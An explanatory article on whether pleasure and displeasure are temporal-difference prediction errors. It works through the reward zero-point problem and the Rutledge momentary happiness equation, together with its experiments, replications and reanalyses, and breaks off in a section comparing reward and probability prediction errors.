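# Is felt valence a prediction error? The momentary happiness equation and the zero point of reward

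## What are reward, prediction error and valence, and why does the zero of reward seem arbitrary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error when its only feedback is a number, called the reward, after each step. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same theory to describe how animals learn from reward and punishment. The theory centres on the temporal-difference error, the amount by which a step turned out better or worse than the learner had estimated. Several authors now hold that pleasure and displeasure consist in this error, so that feeling good just is things going better than expected. This idea is attractive partly because it might settle where zero belongs on the reward scale, which otherwise seems arbitrary.

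### A robot, a shed and an orchard

Suppose a robot moves between two *states*, a shed and an orchard. In the shed it has two possible *actions*, waiting or walking to the orchard. In the orchard it can only pick an apple and carry it back to the shed. Each step brings a *reward*, which in this theory is just a number, and the robot's task is to collect as much reward as possible. Picking an apple brings 3, while waiting and walking to the orchard each bring 1.

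A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For this robot, the two policies worth comparing are waiting forever and going back and forth for apples. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of attempts to build emotions into such agents, gives the formal version: a set of states, a set of actions, a function for the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

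The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 counts as 3 now, 2.7 one step later and 2.43 two steps later. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 0 considers only its next reward, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. In the shed, waiting and walking both give a reward of 1, so a robot with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either. The apple affects its choice only if γ is above 0.

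The *value function*, V(s), is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward it can expect from state s. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Going back and forth is worth more. The shed is then worth 1 + 0.9 × V(orchard) and the orchard 3 + 0.9 × V(shed), and solving these equations gives about 19.47 for the shed and 20.53 for the orchard.

The robot does not start out with these figures. It has to reach them by correcting its estimates after each step, and the correction uses the temporal-difference (TD) error:

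δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the state that the robot has just left, s' is the state it has entered and r is the reward it received on the way. The first two terms together make a fresh estimate of what s was worth, one step later and with one real reward in hand. Subtracting the old estimate leaves the error. The robot then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

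The *learning rate*, α, is a small positive number that sets how far. (Q-learning, a common method that Moerland and colleagues also describe, attaches its estimates to pairs of states and actions, which makes choosing easier, and corrects them with an error of the same form.)

Suppose that the robot has only ever waited, puts both states at 10, and has α = 0.1. It walks to the orchard for the first time, receives 1, and the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. It picks an apple, receives 3 and returns to the shed. Now

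δ = 3 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 2,

and the estimate for the orchard rises from 10 to 10.2. On the next walk to the orchard the robot receives the usual 1, but the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10.2 − 10 = 0.18. The reward on that walk was no surprise. The error is positive because the place the walk led to now has a higher estimate. A plain *reward prediction error*, meaning reward received minus reward expected, would have been zero here, and the TD error extends it by counting changes in expected future reward as well.

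After enough trips, the estimates settle near 19.47 and 20.53 and the errors shrink toward zero. One day the tree is bare, and the robot comes back from the orchard with a reward of 1 instead of the usual 3. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 19.47 − 20.53, or about −2. The reward is positive but the error is negative, so anyone who wants to infer feelings from the robot's numbers has to decide whether to use the reward or the error.

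### A similar signal in the brain

Neuroscientists care about δ because they found a signal very like it in monkeys. Montague et al. (1996) trace the evidence to experiments that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published between 1990 and 1993. These experiments recorded from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine across wide areas of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared these recordings with the TD equation. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired the burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice, which was now fully predicted. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped well below its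 resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

This pattern matches δ, which is positive when reward is better than predicted, zero when it is as predicted, and negative when it is worse. Since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the cells' output is δ plus a resting rate, so firing at the resting rate represents zero error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) puts that rate at 3 to 5 impulses a second, so firing can fall only slightly below it for a negative error, while a positive error can triple it. The basic result has held up. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in rats, although only 13 of 44 neurons changed significantly for unexpected rewards and 7 for omitted ones. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reports that the same reward excites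 the neurons when the animal predicted a small reward and inhibits them when it predicted a large one, so their response depends on how the reward compares with the prediction.

None of this is yet evidence about feeling. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) even argues from the same findings that pleasure corresponds to the reward r rather than the prediction error δ, because after training the dopamine burst comes at the cue, whereas the main pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it. His argument is brief and rests on introspection, and people also enjoy hearing that something good is coming. But it is a fair warning against treating dopamine as a measure of pleasure, and it shows that the choice between reward and prediction error is still open.

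### Valence, happiness and mood

An experience has positive *valence* if it feels good and negative valence if it feels bad. In *Key questions about artificial sentience*, the philosopher Robert Long (2022) lists pain, nausea and regret as negative, and massages and an enjoyable film as positive. Merely seeing a blue square has no valence, although a person may enjoy looking at one. It is not obvious that the displeasure of a bad argument and that of a bad stomach have a common mechanism. Long suspects that they do, and anyone who equates valence with a single quantity has to assume so.

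Three other notions are easy to confuse with valence. *Momentary happiness* is what a person reports when asked "How happy are you right now?", and the report may sum up several feelings at once. *Mood* lasts longer, often for hours or days, and need not be about anything in particular. *Life satisfaction* is a judgement about how one's life is going as a whole. A woman in the dentist's chair may report very low momentary happiness but still be in a good mood and think that her life is going very well.

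Psychologists do not always keep these apart. Moerland and colleagues note that the standard two-dimensional scheme of valence and arousal (how activated a person is) began as a description of "core affect", a longer-term emotional state. The time scale matters for a theory about prediction error because an error belongs to a single step, so its natural counterpart is a passing feeling. Extending a result about momentary happiness to life satisfaction requires further argument.

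### The zero-point problem

A second robot is identical to the first except that its designer subtracts 2 from every reward, so picking an apple brings +1 and every other step brings −1. Adding the same constant, c, to all rewards is called a *reward shift*, and here c is −2. For a robot that goes back and forth, the shed is now worth −0.53 and the orchard 0.53, while waiting forever is worth −10. Each of these values is 20 lower than before. Going for apples is still worth 9.47 more than waiting, so the second robot goes for apples too.

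An observer who watched the two robots for a year could not tell them apart. Yet if reward were pleasure and negative reward were pain, the first robot would feel pleasure at every step and the second would feel pain on every walk to the orchard. The sign of the reward alone cannot determine whether a robot feels pleasure or pain.

Tomasik gives the argument in general form. Let an agent live for a fixed number of steps, T, and try to maximise the sum of its rewards. If the designer adds c to each reward, the new sum is

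Σ(r_t + c) = Tc + Σr_t,

and since the agent can do nothing about Tc, the best course of action stays the same. His example is a program that balances a pole, receiving 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. A large enough c makes every one of its rewards positive. Tomasik finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering should hang on this, all the more because a computer stores a negative number as just another string of ones and zeros. Long uses the pole-balancer as well, and holds that its training and behaviour would be identical under either scheme, though such a claim needs care wherever the agent's own actions decide when the task ends.

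The shift has to be uniform. If the designer of the first robot added 2 only to the reward for waiting, waiting forever would be worth 30 and the robot would never leave the shed. The robot's surroundings also must not react to the number itself. Tomasik imagines a robot that prints out its last reward for a roboticist, who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. The robot sees the roboticist's expression through its camera, so a shift would change what the robot sees. Tomasik regards such cases as rare.

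The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert made the point in 2014 lecture notes for a course on machines and consciousness. Tomasik and Long both quote the notes. Suppose a shift makes all of a robot's negative rewards positive without changing its behaviour. Schubert wrote that the robot "would still behave as if suffering, yelling for help, etc., when injured". So the shift does not seem to have removed the pain.

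Schubert's remark is an argument against trying to abolish suffering by changing a constant in the reward. It doesn't show that the robot was suffering, and it assumes that feeling goes with behaviour, or at least with the structure of the computation behind it. An opponent could reply that valence depends only on the reward number itself, so the shifted robot feels good even while it screams. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but whether the robot felt good or bad would then be unrelated to anything it does, and it is hard to see what evidence could support the view.

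The *zero-point problem* is the question of what fixes the line between good and bad for an agent if a reward shift can change the sign of its rewards but not its behaviour. The reward scale is like the Celsius scale, whose zero is set at the freezing point of water by convention and could be moved without changing the weather. The zero of felt experience does not look arbitrary in this way. Pleasure and pain seem to differ in kind, and Long lists their trade-off around a natural zero as something that needs explaining.

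Behaviour may be a subtler clue to valence than the sign of a reward. Tomasik considers whether an experience is bad if the agent tries to escape it and good if the agent seeks it. This fits injury well enough, but as he notes, the pole-balancer's behaviour could be described as either seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

The zero may be less arbitrary in brains than in programs. Tomasik cites evidence that humans have separate systems for approach and avoidance, and if that is right, moving an event from one system to the other changes more than its label. Signals also use energy. Long mentions the suggestion, which he finds in the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's work on animal welfare, that the balance of pleasure and pain reflects an economical way of coding reward. If the energy a signal uses equals its size, the first robot uses 4 units on a round trip and the second only 2, so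 an economical designer would prefer the second. But any zero between the old 1 and the old 3 would use just as little energy. Saving energy might explain why evolution put the zero somewhere among the usual outcomes, but that alone wouldn't show that feeling switches between unpleasant and pleasant there.

Another response is to look at something other than reward. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that if an agent's happiness were the reward it received, adding a constant to the rewards would make its happiness vary wildly without changing the structure of the problem it faces. They instead define happiness using the agent's own value estimates.

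The TD error, δ, looks like a good candidate for valence. It is zero when a step goes as estimated, so its zero is not a matter of convention in the way that reward's is. In a task that never ends, shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the error unchanged once the estimates have adjusted. On the day of the bare tree, the second robot receives −1, and its error is −1 + 0.9 × (−0.53) − 0.53, which comes to −2, the same as the first robot's.

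But an error is always relative to some estimate, and other theories that measure valence against a standard face a similar worry. Balduzzi (2026), in the October preprint *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, lists several that equate valence with a rate, such as the speed of progress towards a goal or of recovery from a bodily deficit, and asks what fixes their reference point other than a goal or set point that the modeller chose. So it is unclear whether the difficulty about zero goes away if valence is the error and not the reward.

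## What does the momentary happiness equation say, and how was it found?

If feeling good depends on things going better than expected, people's reports of how they feel should follow their prediction errors more closely than their winnings. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested this with a gambling game in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. Happiness surveys often relate people's answers to wealth and other life circumstances, whereas the game let the researchers ask people how they felt dozens of times in one session, knowing each time exactly what they had won and what they could have expected to win.

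### The experiment

Twenty-six healthy adults each lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some choices involved only gains, such as a sure gain against a gamble between nothing and a larger gain. Some involved only losses. Others mixed the two, such as £0 for certain against a gamble between winning 65p and losing 36p. Players who gambled waited six seconds for the result, which stayed on the screen for one second. The money was real, and prizes went up to £3.

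After every two or three choices, the screen showed the question "How happy are you at this moment?" Five seconds later a line appeared, running from "very unhappy" to "very happy", and the player had four seconds to move a cursor along it. Each player gave 63 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The question is about how the player feels overall, not what they think of the last result, and it doesn't mention the game.

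Players began with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. (The £28.51 they "earned", in the paper's wording, includes the initial £20. The reported t-statistic, the average rise divided by its standard error, is 5.7, which fits a rise of £8.51 but not one of £28.51.) Their happiness did not rise with their money, averaging 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a drop small enough to be chance. The stakes were large enough to matter to people, since successive ratings typically differed by about 17 points, but these changes did not add up to a lasting gain. People who made more money did not show a significantly larger change in happiness either, although a sample of 26 could reveal only a fairly strong relationship.

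### The terms of the equation

To explain the ups and downs, Rutledge and colleagues proposed that happiness after trial t is

Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ φ^(t−j) CR_j + w2 Σ φ^(t−j) EV_j + w3 Σ φ^(t−j) RPE_j

where each sum runs over the trials j from the first to the current one.

CR_j is the *certain reward*, the sure amount that the player took on trial j. If the player gambled instead, EV_j is the gamble's *expected value*, which is the average of its two outcomes (£1 for a gamble between £2 and £0). RPE_j is the reward prediction error, here the gamble's outcome minus EV_j. CR_j is zero when the player gambles, and EV_j and RPE_j are both zero when the player takes the sure amount.

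The weights w1, w2 and w3 measure how strongly a pound of each kind affects this person's happiness. The *forgetting factor*, φ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks an event's influence with each trial. The happiness papers write it as γ, but unlike the discount factor, it applies to past events. The average φ was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago has 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the influence of a pound won just now, and a pound won ten trials ago has less than 1%. People varied widely around this average. A pound won five trials ago would keep 33% of its influence at φ = 0.8, but only 1% at φ = 0.4.

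The researchers fitted the constant, the three weights and φ separately for each person. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on expected value was lower than the weight on prediction error. The equation explained an average of 47% of the variance in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47), with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so it described some people well and others rather poorly.

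A fit of this kind can make an equation look better than it is, because the researchers chose its parameters to match the ratings. They therefore also ran a stricter test. If old events hardly matter, the last few trials should be enough to predict the last rating. They fitted the equation to the first 140 trials, used it to predict the final rating from the last ten, and checked whether the remaining error was related to total earnings. It was not (r² = 0.003), so knowing someone's total earnings added essentially nothing to knowing how the last ten trials had gone.

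### What w0 means

The constant w0 is the rating that the equation predicts when the three sums are zero. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, describe it as the baseline from which a person's happiness fluctuates during the task. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats it as a happiness set point, and *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* sets out to replicate a correlation between this baseline and symptoms of depression. So w0 seems to reflect something about the person as well as the rating slider.

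The equation doesn't explain where w0 comes from. If two players with baselines of 35 and 75 each gain 10 points of happiness from the same surprise win, they have had the same prediction error, but one is now at 45 and the other at 85. So if happiness ratings show whether a person feels good or bad overall, much of that information is in w0, which doesn't come from the prediction errors in the game. The equation also doesn't specify which rating is neutral. The fitting procedure would work just as well if people felt neutral at 40 or 60 as it would if they felt neutral at the middle of the line.

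Some analyses remove the constant. Researchers often *standardise* the ratings by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by that person's standard deviation, which stops people who use the whole line from dominating the results. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues did this when they compared rival equations, so they dropped w0. An equation fitted this way describes how someone's happiness varies around its own average, but not whether that average was pleasant.

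### Some worked examples

Daswani and Leike's *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the weights from the scanner experiment as 0.52 for certain reward, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. These weights are for standardised ratings, so an effect of 0.8 means 0.8 of a person's own standard deviation. For someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points on the slider, that would be 12 points. The paper gives no unit for the money, but the stakes in the scanner were in pounds, so the weights are presumably per pound.

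The table shows the effect of a single trial on the rating that comes straight after it, leaving aside whatever remains from earlier trials.

| What happens | CR | EV | RPE | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player takes a sure £1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.52 |
| The player gambles on £2 or £0 and gets £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.35 + 0.8 = +1.15 |
| The player gambles on £2 or £0 and gets £0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45 |
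| The player gambles on £0 or losing £2 and gets £0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.35 + 0.8 = +0.45 |
| The player gambles on £0 or losing £2 and loses £2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.35 − 0.8 = −1.15 |

In two of these cases the player ends the trial with the same amount of money they had before. Getting £0 lowers happiness by 0.45 if the alternative was winning £2, and raises it by 0.45 if the alternative was losing £2. If happiness depended only on winnings, it would change by the same amount in both cases.

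The effects then fade. Two trials after the £2 win, 0.61² of it is left, which takes 1.15 down to about 0.43.

The table also shows why expectation can have a positive weight and still, on balance, make people less happy. The expected value of a gamble enters the equation twice, once in its own term and once inside the prediction error, where it has a minus sign. Writing R for the outcome of the gamble,

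w2 × EV + w3 × (R − EV) = w3 × R + (w2 − w3) × EV,

and with the numbers above this is 0.8 × R − 0.45 × EV. For a given outcome, each extra pound of expectation therefore costs 0.45. Winning £2 adds 1.15 if the other possible outcome was £0, since the player already expected £1 on average. It adds 1.6 if the other outcome was losing £2 and the player expected nothing. The net effect of expectation is negative whenever w3 is larger than w2, which is why Rutledge and colleagues went on testing for that difference in every version of the experiment.

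The positive weight on EV means that a player who has just chosen a promising gamble is happier while waiting for the result. Low expectations would take that happiness away, so the equation doesn't imply that people should always expect the worst. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells passengers there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and then tells them the delay will be one hour. If each hour of delay is as bad as losing £1, the expected value was −3 and the prediction error is +2, so the overall effect is −1.05 + 1.6 = +0.55. Simply announcing the one-hour delay would have an effect of −0.52. The passengers who were warned of a longer delay end up happier, but they felt worse before the good news came, and the researchers note that an airline might have other reasons not to try this.

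### How close is this to temporal-difference error?

Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how well they are going. But in its equation, a sure £1 raises happiness by 0.52. The player knows what they will get when they choose it, so it involves no prediction error in the equation's sense.

This term can be read as a TD error. When the two options appear, the player learns whether this trial is a good one. Before that, they could expect only an average trial, which was worth about 6p, since players gained £8.51 over 150 trials. A sure £1 is much better than that, so it produces a TD error of about +£0.94 when the options appear and none when the money arrives. An attractive gamble also produces a positive TD error when the options appear. On this reading, the CR and EV terms stand for errors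 at the start of the trial, and the RPE term stands for the error at the end. Rutledge and colleagues claim only that their quantities are closely related to TD errors, which seems right.

The equation differs from a running total of TD errors because the error at the end of a gamble counts for more than the error at the start. In a gamble worth £1 on average, the first error is EV minus 6p and the second is R minus EV. If both had the same weight, EV would cancel out, leaving R minus 6p, and happiness would depend on the money received, regardless of what that gamble was expected to pay. The first error may count for less because it has faded slightly by the time of the rating, but the equation can't show this because it measures forgetting in whole trials. The CR and EV terms are also measured from £0, so adding a constant to every payoff would change the equation's predictions without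 changing the RPE term.

### Checking the ratings

Players might have answered the happiness question by estimating how well they were doing, and they might have estimated badly because the scanner version showed their total only after each block of 50 trials. Rutledge and colleagues therefore ran the game again with 22 people, half of them from the original group, and kept the current total on the screen throughout, including during the ratings. If people were reporting their earnings, their ratings should have followed the total closely.

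The three weights were again positive, with the weight on EV below the weight on RPE. Earnings were more closely related to the change in happiness this time (r² = 0.19, just significant). When the researchers again predicted the final rating from the last ten trials, the remaining error was not significantly related to earnings, but the r² was 0.094, much higher than the 0.003 in the scanner experiment. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, or it could be a modest real effect of seeing the total. The result makes it unlikely that players based their ratings only on the earnings shown on the screen, but it doesn't show that earnings had no influence.

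In the original experiment, players saw the result of every gamble. The same expectation pleased them when they chose and disappointed them when the result came in, so the researchers could use a statistical model to estimate only the combined effect. To separate these effects, they ran a further experiment in the laboratory with 21 of the original 26 players. After half of the gambles, players saw only the words "outcome added to total" instead of the result. The money still counted, but they had no result to be pleased or disappointed about yet.

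Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value made these players happier even when they never saw the outcome. Because the two roles of expectation could now be separated, Rutledge and colleagues also split the prediction error into reward and expected value and gave each its own weight. If happiness responds to the difference between them, reward should have a positive weight at the time of the result and expected value a negative one, and both did. People with larger positive weights on reward also tended to have larger negative weights on expectation (r = −0.58), which fits the same account. This is better evidence for prediction error than the original fit, because a model that includes prediction error as a single term assumes that reward and expectation have equal and opposite weights. In the same experiment, an equation that used the gamble's reward instead of its prediction error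 fitted only somewhat worse, with a median r² of 0.39 against 0.43, and other equations can describe ratings of this kind about as well as the prediction error equation does.

There was also the slider to worry about. The cursor always started at the midpoint, which might have pulled people's answers back towards the middle and so hidden a real rise in happiness. In that case, people who usually rated themselves below the midpoint should have drifted upwards as they made money, since the pull and the earnings would work in the same direction. Among 2,211 such people in the smartphone version of the game, happiness went from 42 to 43. (Daswani and Leike, who reanalysed the smartphone data, write that the slider started at a random position. The original paper says that it started at the midpoint in all experiments.)

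### The smartphone version

The smartphone game was part of a free app called The Great Brain Experiment. Players started with 500 points, made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. The paper covers 18,420 players, who gave over 200,000 ratings. They were anonymous and unpaid, so they had less reason than laboratory volunteers to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups of 200. The three weights were positive in all 92 groups, and the weight on EV was significantly lower than the weight on RPE in all but one. As in the scanner, average earnings rose during the game but happiness did not. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at each player's first rating after a choice. At that point the player had made just two or three choices and could hardly have worked out what the experiment was about.

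The researchers also used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict the ratings in the other experiments, without refitting them. The median r² was above 0.23 in each. That is about half of what the equation achieves when they fit it to each person, but the weights still carry over to some extent from paid volunteers in London to people playing for points on their phones. A sample this large makes a fluke very unlikely. We can learn less from it about whether the equation would work outside this kind of game, since everyone played more or less the same one.

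### Activity in the brain

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indirectly reflect brain cell activity. The brain results come from 24 of the 26 people because two moved their heads too much.

Rutledge and colleagues focused on the *ventral striatum*, a region deep in the brain that receives many of the connections from dopamine neurons. Its activity while people saw their options and results correlated with the happiness they reported afterwards. This activity also increased with certain reward, expected value and prediction error, the same quantities that explained the ratings. When the researchers split the prediction error into its parts, activity at the time of the result went up with the reward and down with the expected value.

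Events in the game were related both to activity in the striatum and to happiness. To test whether the events change happiness by way of the striatum, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which checks whether activity in the region statistically accounts for the connection between the events and the ratings. The result was not significant. They suggest this may be because players have nothing to learn in the task, since the odds are always 50–50 and shown on the screen. They predicted that mediation would appear in a task where people have to learn from their errors, and only in those who succeed. That is a reasonable idea, but this experiment provides no evidence for it. The scans don't show that the prediction error signal in the striatum produces changes in happiness, let alone that the signal and the feeling are the same thing.

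When the question appeared, activity in the ventral striatum was unrelated to the answer (P = 0.97), but activity in the right *anterior insula* was related to it. Other studies have linked this part of the cortex to awareness of emotions and of the state of the body. Before the experiment, Rutledge and colleagues had asked everyone, "Taken all together, how happy are you with your life these days?" The insula's response was similar in people who were more and less happy with their lives, which suggests that it was related to momentary happiness and not to life satisfaction.

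A defender of the identity claim might say that the striatum computes the error and the insula is involved in reporting it. The scans are equally consistent with the possibility that the feeling depends on the insula and that the striatum is only one influence on it.

### An independent replication

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, repeated the behavioural part of the experiment with 50 people. They registered their plan in March 2016, before collecting any data, and used the original computer code. But they halved the amounts and put them in euros, started players with €5 instead of £20, and always showed players their total except while they were rating their happiness. After technical trouble in the university's computer labs, the team tested people at one author's home or in another quiet place.

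The replication met all three of its criteria: a fit about as good as the original, positive values for all three weights, and a higher weight on prediction error than on expected value. The average R² was 0.54. With happiness on a scale from 0 to 1, the average weights per euro were 0.14 for certain reward, 0.06 for expected value and 0.15 for prediction error. With these weights, a gamble between €2 and €0 adds 0.21 to happiness if the player wins and subtracts 0.09 if the player gets nothing, so the signs are the same as before. A sure €1 adds 0.14, almost as much as a positive prediction error of €1.

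Events influenced happiness for longer than in the original study. The average forgetting factor was 0.81, up from 0.61, which means an event kept about 35% of its effect after five trials. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues think that showing people their total may have made them more aware of how they were doing over the long run. That is plausible, and it would mean that the speed of forgetting depends partly on what people can see and isn't a constant of human psychology.

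The team also tried a *hierarchical* analysis, which fits everyone together and pulls unusual individuals' estimates towards the group average. All three weights were still positive and the weight on RPE still exceeded that on EV, but the average R² fell to 0.32. Presumably the individual analyses fit better partly because they tailor the estimates so closely to each person. The team found no significant correlation between the weights and neuroticism, extraversion or general sensitivity to reward and punishment, which leaves the large differences between individuals unexplained. They also warn that the equation needs a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and that decisions outside the laboratory may never include a sure outcome.

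Other researchers have since used the equation with similar results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* applied it to four gambling datasets and found a higher weight on RPE than on EV in all of them, with an average R² between 0.47 and 0.69. Its version of the equation adds a term for gradual drift in happiness over the session.

### Raising dopamine with a drug

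All of these results are correlations between what happened in the game and what people said. Giving people a drug can test for a causal effect, because the experimenter decides who takes it and when. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2015) gave thirty healthy adults L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that the brain turns into dopamine. Each person played a similar game twice, once after taking L-DOPA and once after a placebo.

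On L-DOPA, people gambled more often when they stood to gain, but not when they stood to lose. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015), a summary by the journal's publisher, people on the placebo were happier after large rewards than after small ones. On L-DOPA, they were as happy after small rewards as after large ones, and happier after small rewards than they had been on the placebo.

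This suggests that dopamine has some causal influence on how people feel about a reward, which the scans could not show. But it doesn't quite fit a simple prediction-error account. If L-DOPA multiplied the effect of every prediction error, it should have widened the gap in happiness between large and small wins, but the gap disappeared. The researchers speculate that L-DOPA may lead to a similar release of dopamine whatever the size of the reward. If so, happiness would still follow the dopamine signal, which would no longer track the prediction error.

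Dopamine doesn't seem to lift mood by itself. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012) found that neither of two doses of L-DOPA changed positive mood in healthy volunteers. Rutledge and colleagues cited this result in 2014, when they suggested that dopamine affects how happiness changes in response to particular events. The later experiment fits that suggestion, since its effect on happiness appeared after small rewards.

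## Do the data show that happiness follows prediction errors rather than rewards?

The simplest alternative to the happiness equation is that people feel good when they win and bad when they lose, whatever they expected, and that the feeling then fades. Daswani and Leike compared the two ideas in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the ratings from the smartphone game.

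### The smartphone ratings again

Daswani and Leike removed 762 players who had given the same rating every time, which left 17,658. They ignored the rating before the first trial, so each player contributed 11 ratings. They then tried three accounts of what makes a trial pleasant or unpleasant. The first is the TD error of a player who expects the better of the sure amount and the gamble's average, and who forecasts later trials from the average outcome so far. The second is Rutledge's mixture of certain reward, expected value and prediction error, with the weights from the scanner experiment. The third is the number of points won or lost. In all three, the effect of a trial fades at a rate that Daswani and Leike chose separately for each player.

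The median r² was 0.41 for the TD error, 0.47 for Rutledge's equation and 0.46 for points alone. So the points-only equation, which has no term for expectations, fit better than the TD error and almost as well as Rutledge's equation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the TD error, because Rutledge's weights came from human ratings, whereas Daswani and Leike wrote down their equation before looking at the data. When they made losses count about 1.7 times as much as gains, a ratio suggested by people's choices, the median for the TD error rose to 0.48. But they report this adjustment only for their own equation, and it might have raised the median for points alone as much. The estimates for individuals also look shaky. For most players the best forgetting factor was close to 0 or 1, which would mean that they rated either the last trial alone or everything since the start. Daswani and Leike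 suggest that people were unsure which the question was about. Some of the extreme values may also be noise, since each player gave only 11 ratings.

They call the result inconclusive because the game makes it hard to separate prediction errors from rewards. An average trial was worth 5.5 points, but a player could win or lose as much as 220 on a single trial. Suppose a player expects 5.5 points every time. Winning 100 is then an error of +94.5, and losing 100 is an error of −105.5. Each error is the reward minus 5.5, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so errors and rewards would predict this player's ratings equally well. Real players' expectations also vary with the options on the screen, but the result of a gamble still moves reward and error in the same direction, since a win brings both more points and a positive error.

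Making the game more generous would not by itself separate prediction errors from rewards. If the average trial were worth 500 points, errors and rewards would still differ by a constant, so the correlations would be the same. To separate them, researchers need expectations that vary from trial to trial independently of the outcomes, or they can use the level of the ratings to test whether winning 400 points in such a game feels bad.

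### Feelings can depend on both

Happiness could also depend partly on reward and partly on prediction error. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, offer a way to divide the effect between them. They point out that comparing the weights of reward and prediction error in the same statistical model doesn't work, because prediction error is reward minus expectation. Once the model has accounted for reward, the weight on the error measures only the effect of expectation.

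Their solution is to estimate the effects of reward and expectation separately and look at the pattern. If only prediction error matters, a pound of expectation should lower the rating by exactly as much as a pound of reward raises it. If only reward matters, expectation should have no effect. Suppose that an extra pound of reward, R, raises someone's rating by 8 points and an extra pound of expectation, E, lowers it by 3. Then

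8R − 3E = 3(R − E) + 5R,

so prediction error explains 3 of the 8 points and reward explains the other 5.

The happiness equation can be split in the same way. With the weights from the scanner experiment, the effect of a gamble is 0.8R − 0.45EV, which equals 0.45(R − EV) + 0.35R. By this accounting, a little over half of the effect of winning comes from the prediction error and the rest from the reward.

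The theory that feelings are TD errors can explain the second part. If a rating gives equal weight to the error when the options appear and the error when the result arrives, EV cancels out. A rating of the whole trial can therefore depend on reward even if every momentary feeling in it was an error. To test the TD account properly, we need to know how people felt about the outcome itself.

### Winning matters more than the prize

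Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated two kinds of prediction error that usually occur together. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. Before each choice, they saw how many points they would get if each car won. These amounts were random and unrelated to the cars' chances of winning, which people had to learn from the results. The better car won 80% of the time in both tasks. It was the same car throughout the stable task, but in the volatile task the cars swapped roles every 20 races. Each task had 80 races, and every three or four races participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?"

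If a person thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning 40 points, the expected reward is 32 points. If the car wins, the reward prediction error is +8. The *probability prediction error* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated chance of winning, or 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. If the prize had been 10 points, the reward error would have been +2, but the probability error would still have been +0.2. Only the probability error is useful for learning which car is better.

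The table shows how well several equations fitted the ratings. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures each equation's fit, with a penalty for every adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence for the equation with the lower score.

| What the equation uses | r², stable | BIC, stable | r², volatile | BIC, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
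| Reward prediction error | 0.38 | −299 | 0.39 | −319 |
| Points won | 0.36 | −242 | 0.44 | −471 |
| Probability prediction error | 0.50 | −698 | 0.44 | −559 |
| Estimated probability and probability prediction error | 0.58 | −882 | 0.62 | −1146 |
| Wins and losses | 0.57 | −848 | 0.63 | −1181 |

Probability errors accounted for happiness better than reward errors, by 399 in the stable task and 240 in the volatile one. Reward errors did better than points won by 57 in the stable task but worse by 152 in the volatile one.

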